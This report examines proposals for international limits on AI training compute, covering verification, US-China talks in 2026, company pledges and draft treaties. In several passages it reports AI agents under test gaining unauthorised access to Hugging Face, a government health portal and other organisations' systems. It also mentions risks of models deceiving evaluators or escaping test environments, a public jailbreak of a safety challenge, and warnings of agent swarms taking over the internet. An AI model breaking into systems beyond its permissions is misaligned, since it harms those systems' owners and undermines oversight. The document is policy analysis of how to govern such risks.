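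This check does not find unregistered chips. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate, and governments would have to trace many of those after they had shipped. A register would be much easier to keep for new chips, as long as only a few manufacturers still made them.

### How long it would take

Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency kept doubling every eight months, a fixed compute limit would permit systems equivalent to 300 times the original compute after five and a half years, and 4,000 times after eight. Chip production may also become less concentrated by then, making the hardware harder to control.

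Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to resist every attack, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach. States could also begin with measures that don't require new chips, such as declarations, whistleblower programmes and power meters, although the meters still need trials in real data centres.

Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and that all of them grew out of weaker ones. International nuclear inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more.

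## Where do governments and companies stand on limiting AI development?

As of early December 2026, no governments have agreed to limit the computing power that developers use to train AI. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. The United States says they also agree that people should take part in military decisions that involve AI.

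### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

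Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

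The United States and China have not published a definition of an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, by comparison, lists what a government must report.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, because it has to know about an incident before it can warn the other government.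 He also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information, so even a duty to inform involves the trade-off between transparency and security.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks with China, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A government can share its testing methods and report every accident without limiting the size of the systems it trains.

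Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not, because a single drone strike is probably not a major military action.

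The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, and in October it voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

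| Date | What the two countries agreed | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **2024, Lima** | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. | A limit on use, with no checks |
| **May 2026, Beijing** | The two governments will hold talks on AI. | Talks |
| **September 2026, Washington** | They will hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel. | Talks and a duty to inform |
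| **November 2026, Shenzhen** | Humans take part in military decisions, by Bessent's account. | A limit on use, with no published definitions or checks |

The two limits on use are more like the 1925 gas protocol than a cap on arsenals, because they leave each side free to build and train what it wants. The Lima statement was probably the easier to accept, since neither government seems to want a machine to decide on nuclear war.

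### Did the incidents of 2026 bring the two sides together?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. These incidents could help test the near-miss claim, although nobody has established how close any of them came to a catastrophe.

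The incidents do not appear to have started the diplomacy, since Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks two months earlier. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials were already exploring an emergency channel before the May summit, and attributes their interest to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the first round.

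If a shock did change American policy, it was therefore more likely Mythos than the break-ins. Mythos was a demonstration of what AI could do rather than an accident. The White House had previously shown little interest in reviving the Geneva talks. But a new model can also make a government keener to stay ahead. In June, Bessent still called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

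The July incidents may have affected what the two governments discussed. Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a shared threat, and shortly before the September summit the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The Cuban missile crisis likewise affected the hotline more directly than the test ban.

On 13 September, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He said much the same after the Shenzhen summit. Research suggests that earlier crises led to arms control mainly when leaders already believed in it, and neither Trump's remarks nor Bessent's show a belief in arms control for AI.

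It is too early to call the test a failure. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the same interval after the break-in at Hugging Face ends in April 2027. But negotiators in 1962 already had a draft treaty, while the United States and China are not known to be discussing a draft limit on compute.

### What the two governments think of a slowdown

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

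Trump has left some room for milder rules. After the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announced "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But he would not accept regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would permit testing requirements and incident reports, but probably not a cap low enough to hold back the leading companies.

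China has not clearly rejected an AI slowdown in its official statements, although news reports often say it has. It has not offered to accept a limit either. On 14 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which called for slower development and for keeping China behind. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that Guo was objecting to how Amodei had presented China, not to any particular method of slowing down.

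China's safety guidance lists some of the dangers that American executives worry about, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. The guidance recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Under these rules, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator is stationed in a laboratory.

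A slowdown would also affect the United States and China differently. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The Soviet Union, also behind, had a similar reason to be wary of the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

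Trump is more open to limits on nuclear weapons than on AI. Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that he called for arms-control talks among the United States, Russia and China at the September summit. A nuclear limit would cost American companies little compared with a limit on AI. That may explain the difference in his attitudes, but so may governments' decades of experience in counting warheads.

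### What the companies propose

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation with other countries, including China.

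The evaluators would have continuing access to training, and a model that showed a specified dangerous ability would trigger a checkpoint. Unlike a compute limit, which is based on the number of operations used in training, this rule would not become looser as training grew more efficient. However, evaluators would need much deeper access than reading a power meter requires.

Amodei combined these proposals with measures to preserve the American lead. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop companies from using American models' outputs to train their own without permission, and prevent the theft of finished models. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its effect on competition as well as safety.

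Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he cites Meta's own delay as an example of restraint.

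OpenAI has also paused work after incidents. It stopped some training for two weeks in August, and in late September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Like the nuclear powers' pauses in testing, OpenAI's pause is not binding.

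On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but they did not agree to train less. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though it might make a later treaty easier to check because auditors would already know the laboratories.

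### The money at stake

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this pays for AI data centres. Alphabet and Amazon have since raised their planned spending.

AI companies' revenue is also growing quickly. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. OpenAI's figure is less certain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled since 2025.

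CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business when it gave them up, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their revenue from AI. Under a cap on training, they could still sell the systems they already have, so only part of this income is at risk. But investors have paid for expected growth, much of which depends on better systems, and a company loses money on a data centre it has built but cannot fully use.

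Companies in both countries earn money from AI, so a limit would leave less surplus for rewarding compliance than in the earlier worked example, where only one state had income to lose.

Some critics suspect that companies call for a slowdown because they are short of money. Zhao uses China's experience to argue that financial pressure can either speed up or slow down development. A company whose investors want growth has reason to release products faster, while one that cannot pay for enough computing may postpone training. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and a third, Moonshot, has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Financial pressure alone therefore does not show whether a call for restraint is sincere.

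### The dispute over chips

The United States already restricts China's computing power through export controls. China has not agreed to these controls, so they are not arms control in the sense used here. The most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that the companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

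On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported during the summit that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later in November. The wider trade truce has a deadline in January, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

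Chip export controls could help or hinder a compute limit. Washington could offer to relax them in return for verified restraint. But they make it easier for Beijing to see any American proposal for a limit as another way to hold China back. And if they encourage China to build its own chip industry, inspectors will have more factories to watch, including some in China, which has little reason to share its production records. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle.

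### What the public wants

American polls show broad support for caution. When Gallup asked U.S. adults in the spring of 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

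Both polls predate the 2026 incidents, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind. Neither question covered a treaty with China or any downside to limits. People who favour safety rules in general might be less willing to accept a limit if it meant slower growth or if they thought China would cheat.

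## What terms could make a compute limit acceptable?

The United States and China are not known to be discussing a limit on compute, so the detailed proposals come from researchers. The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the world knows how to do it safely. They think that could take decades, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

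### Ceilings on training

The draft applies different rules to training runs of different sizes.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no approval. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology |
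| Further training of a system older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is lower than what many developers already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴. People could keep using these older models under the draft, partly because anyone can download many of them.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, continuously monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and sell existing AI services. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would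 have to switch them off.

The draft also bans or controls research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, because advances in these areas would let developers get around the ceiling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and a small unmonitored cluster could do in a week what the treaty was meant to prevent.

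To check this, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Most of the precedents they cite for restricting research are national, such as the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it.

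### Who would decide, and what would happen to a cheat

A council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. The head of the technical body could change the ceiling at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Amendments would bind every party as soon as the council agreed. The Montreal Protocol's parties can also tighten limits without a new ratification, but they need only a two-thirds majority.

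A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours, much faster than the chemical weapons treaty requires. However, every council member must consent to the order, so as written the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment, but this draft gives two of them a veto over inspections too. The two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to catch each other cheating.

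The draft is also unusually explicit about force. If sanctions and other pressure failed, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that a state was using to build superintelligence. It would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out deters cheating and makes it harder to use the treaty as a pretext for war. One of their precedents is the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, has no nuclear weapons. Neither of those two countries would be likely to tolerate a strike on its data centres just because the treaty defined it as protective.

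### A bargain with no ceiling

Under the agreement Daley describes, a large training run would be illegal only if the developer had not declared it or had refused monitoring. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and could ask for access if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and how to respond, for example by adding inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

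Requiring notice of large training runs would cost companies much less than a ceiling on compute, and it would not restrict research or require either country to stop developing AI. It would not prevent anyone from training a dangerous system, but a government that learned of a large run at the start would have weeks or months to react before the system was ready. By contrast, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires a warning only after something has gone wrong.

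### A global licensing system

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting training above a compute threshold. The paper doesn't set the threshold, but it mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical proposal.

Their plan relies more on the chips themselves than the Scher draft does. Each chip could carry a licence for a fixed number of operations and stop working once it had used them up, unless an authority renewed the licence. Manufacturers could add a simple version through a software update within about a year, but a well-equipped government might forge licences or bypass the update. More secure hardware would take several years to develop. A developer could split a large run into smaller ones under the limit, so the plan adds a register of chips, identity checks on people who rent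 computing power, and annual production quotas like those the United States sets for manufacturers of controlled drugs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that an expert panel could lower the threshold when a developer reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. The adjustments would then be based on measured progress instead of an assumed rate.

They pay less attention to whether rivals would accept such a system. They suggest that a body under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could set the export rules, but China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD. They give the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of places that would share out production quotas. China would probably see this as an extension of American export controls.

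### Making up for lost income

Profit can prevent a deal because a state gives up income for as long as it complies. The Scher draft reduces this loss by letting companies run the systems they already have. Most businesses use AI without training large models, so the limit would mainly affect a few developers and their suppliers. But those companies have invested in data centres because they expect better systems. Scher and colleagues point out that if the American government took over private chips to enforce the treaty, the constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

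A higher compute ceiling would cost less. If it were above what nearly every company wanted to use, only the largest developers would lose income. Exempting them too would defeat the treaty's purpose, because they are the developers most likely to build something dangerous.

Countries could also share the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries pool resources so that they do not all need their own programmes, and that members get access to computing facilities for permitted work. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept limits in exchange for useful technology. Neither proposal specifies an amount or which countries would pay.

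Setting a fair payment would be hard. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays developing countries the extra cost of using substitutes, which accountants can estimate for each factory. But nobody knows how much an AI system would have been worth if it had been trained. Access to existing systems is easier to promise, but it would do little for the United States and China, which already have them.

### Keeping outsiders from gaining

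A limit would be of little use if developers could move to a country that had not joined. The Scher draft would normally deny such countries AI chips and the machines that make them, while members could buy chips under monitoring. These rules resemble the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, and they might work because few companies make advanced chips.

Even between members, sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese approval. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can produce them for much longer, so a country might otherwise join, build up its own industry and leave. To discourage leaving, the draft would also require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, destroy or hand over its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The rule might keep a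 small country in, but it would be almost impossible to enforce against the United States or China, because the only remaining pressure would be sanctions or force.

Taiwan needs special arrangements because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors already visit its nuclear plants under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

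### Terms for a leader and a follower

Finke uses an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. An equal ceiling would let the United States keep using its stronger systems but forbid China to train anything comparable with the methods available when it signed. China would have the same objection the Soviet Union had to the missile freeze proposed in 1964. The United States, for its part, could no longer extend its lead, and Scher and colleagues list giving up that lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

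None of the three proposals sets a ratio between the two countries. A treaty modelled on the Washington Naval Treaty could apply the same ceiling to every training run and set a ratio between the countries' total stocks of chips. If the United States could have five million chips and China three million, American companies could serve more customers than Chinese companies but could not train larger systems. However, the same chips can run military software, so China might come to resent the ratio, as Japan did.

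Another possibility is for the United States to stop large training runs first and let China continue until it caught up, which would take about seven months if progress continued at the same pace. Both could then sign on equal terms. But China could refuse to sign once it had caught up, and the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. A binding treaty signed at the start would reduce that risk, since China would have to break it instead of merely declining to join.

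### Notice first, limits later

Rivals may not trust each other enough to accept a compute limit immediately, so Scher and colleagues outline a path in stages, which they call hypothetical.

The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then give each other confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notice of large training runs. In the next stage they would negotiate the ceiling while testing ways to check it, and the full treaty would follow.

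The notice given in the second stage is close to Daley's bargain, so governments could adopt it without deciding whether they want a ceiling. They would also learn whether the monitoring worked and how much it revealed.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly because of what each side would have lost if the process had stopped halfway. If talks on a compute limit stopped after the reporting stage, each country would know where the other's large data centres were and how powerful they were. Satellites can already find the biggest sites. The exchange would also be fairer than the one proposed in the Baruch Plan, because both countries would have revealed the same kind of information.

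Moving smaller clusters into monitored sites is riskier. It would make chips easier to disable if a country cheated, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage, but it would also make them easier to destroy in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises what the other side could gain from a conflict. A government might therefore accept notice but refuse to concentrate its chips.

Delay also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and that governments may build secret data centres. They also argue that once a dangerous system exists, inspectors will have to monitor its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. In August 2025, existing systems did not seem to them capable enough to make this urgent. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that judgement because they involved agents that companies had already trained. A ceiling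 on new training would not have stopped those agents from running.

### How the limit would end

A government is more likely to accept a restriction if it knows how the restriction can end. Finke considers a ceiling like the one in the Scher draft, adopted by China and the members of NATO, and asks what should allow the parties to raise it. The conditions in this table differ in how well they track the real danger, how easily the parties can tell whether each condition has been met, and how much freedom they leave each government.

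| Condition for raising the ceiling | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparations | High | Medium | Medium |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |

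Of the possible conditions for raising a compute ceiling, progress in safety relates most directly to the danger, but a safety test can give false confidence. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the ceiling too early. Under a rule based on incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the ceiling could deliberately cause an incident.

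Since nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke recommends that the agreement last five years and set up a new organisation to propose them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, under which states researched the problem before accepting binding cuts, except that the ceiling would apply during the research.

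A compute limit's acceptability depends heavily on whether the limit continues or ends when the parties disagree. Under the Scher draft, which has no end date, the limit stays until both the United States and China agree to change it. Either could keep it in place indefinitely, which might deter the other from signing. Under Finke's plan, disagreement eventually ends the limit, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait. New START shows that an expiry date can end a limit without either side having to break it.

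### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The main worry is that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a system at the ceiling and begins building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before it finished. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a much larger one, using a gigawatt of power, is 12 months. Finke based the notice period on the shorter figure. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% of notice periods were four months or shorter.

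The argument depends on a ceiling roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. It does not apply to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could reach in about 12 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. An outsider could install a thousand chips much faster than build a giant data centre, so even four months might be too long.

A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave and race ahead. The 12-month period in the Scher draft would give the others longer to react, but it would also delay a member facing a real threat from outside the treaty. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Monitoring chip sales could reduce that chance, but governments might still refuse to sign a treaty they could not leave.

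### If the leader expects to stay ahead

Daley thinks even an agreement to give notice may fail if one country expects its lead to last. Earlier nuclear agreements were possible partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that expected AI to give it a decisive and permanent advantage would not have that reason for restraint, and giving notice would only help its rival catch up.

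An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that expectation. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 10 in total. The leader would get 9 if its lead lasted and 5 if the follower caught up. The follower will reject any treaty that gives it less than 3, so the leader can get at most 7 by signing one. If the leader thinks its lead has a 20% chance of lasting, it expects 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 from the race and can do better by signing. At 80%, it expects 8.2 and does better by racing.

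Scher and colleagues reply that developers do not know how to control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race would probably not survive. The table shows how likely the leader must think it is that the race ends in catastrophe before it prefers a treaty worth 7.

| Chance that the lead lasts | Value of racing without a catastrophe | Risk needed if a catastrophe leaves the leader with 0 | Risk needed if it counts as a loss of 100 |
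|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | Any | Any |
| 80% | 8.2 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 8.8 | 20% | 1.7% |

A leader that considers extinction far worse than losing the race would therefore sign even if it thought the risk was small. This answers Daley's worry well, but only for a government that believes the danger is real and that its own developers could not avoid it. The example also assumes that a treaty removes the risk completely. If the follower might cheat and cause the same catastrophe, the leader would need a stronger reason to sign.

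### Where to set the ceiling

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous system. A limit high enough for the leading companies to accept might therefore be too high to prevent one. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a developer could use about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3.

A ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, would stop the leading developers from training another model on the scale of those they already sell. Governments would have to accept inspectors in data centres, limits on research and slower growth in one of their most valuable industries. Scher and colleagues reply that exemptions would allow useful specialised systems, and that restricting research would remove the need to keep lowering the ceiling. They chose a low number because they think allowing a dangerous system would be much worse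 than forbidding a safe one.

Finke suggests that a treaty might avoid this choice by limiting what a system can do. It could ban AI that can copy itself or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level of skill, however much compute was used to train it. Harmless commercial systems could then grow, so less income would be at stake. But no one has yet defined these abilities in a reliable way that developers could not get round, and inspectors would need to test the systems directly.

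### Whether the danger justifies any limit

Some people reject a ceiling at any level because they think the danger is too small or too speculative. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents thought that if AI came to outperform humans at every task, there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most thought the chance was lower.

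Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry, and that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. But those regulators can estimate the risk from a reactor using records of equipment failures and accidents, while the 10% figure for AI is a judgement. Someone who thinks the true figure is far lower could reasonably decide that a halt lasting decades would be worse than the risk, because it would delay medical and economic progress.

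Critics can also argue that societies usually adapt to dangerous technologies by building defences. Scher and colleagues answer that defences may arrive too late, since AI might be able to attack computer networks before anyone has secured them. They add that some threats, such as engineered diseases, may always be easier to create than to stop. Their answer is plausible for particular weapons, but it could justify narrower rules on biology or cyberattacks instead of a ceiling on all large training runs.

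Another objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power, because they would monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

They also point out that a halt could reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and misuse, so people who do not fear extinction might still support it. But those people would have less reason to accept the most expensive terms. A government that mainly worries about a rival surprising it could get much of what it wants by being notified of large training runs.
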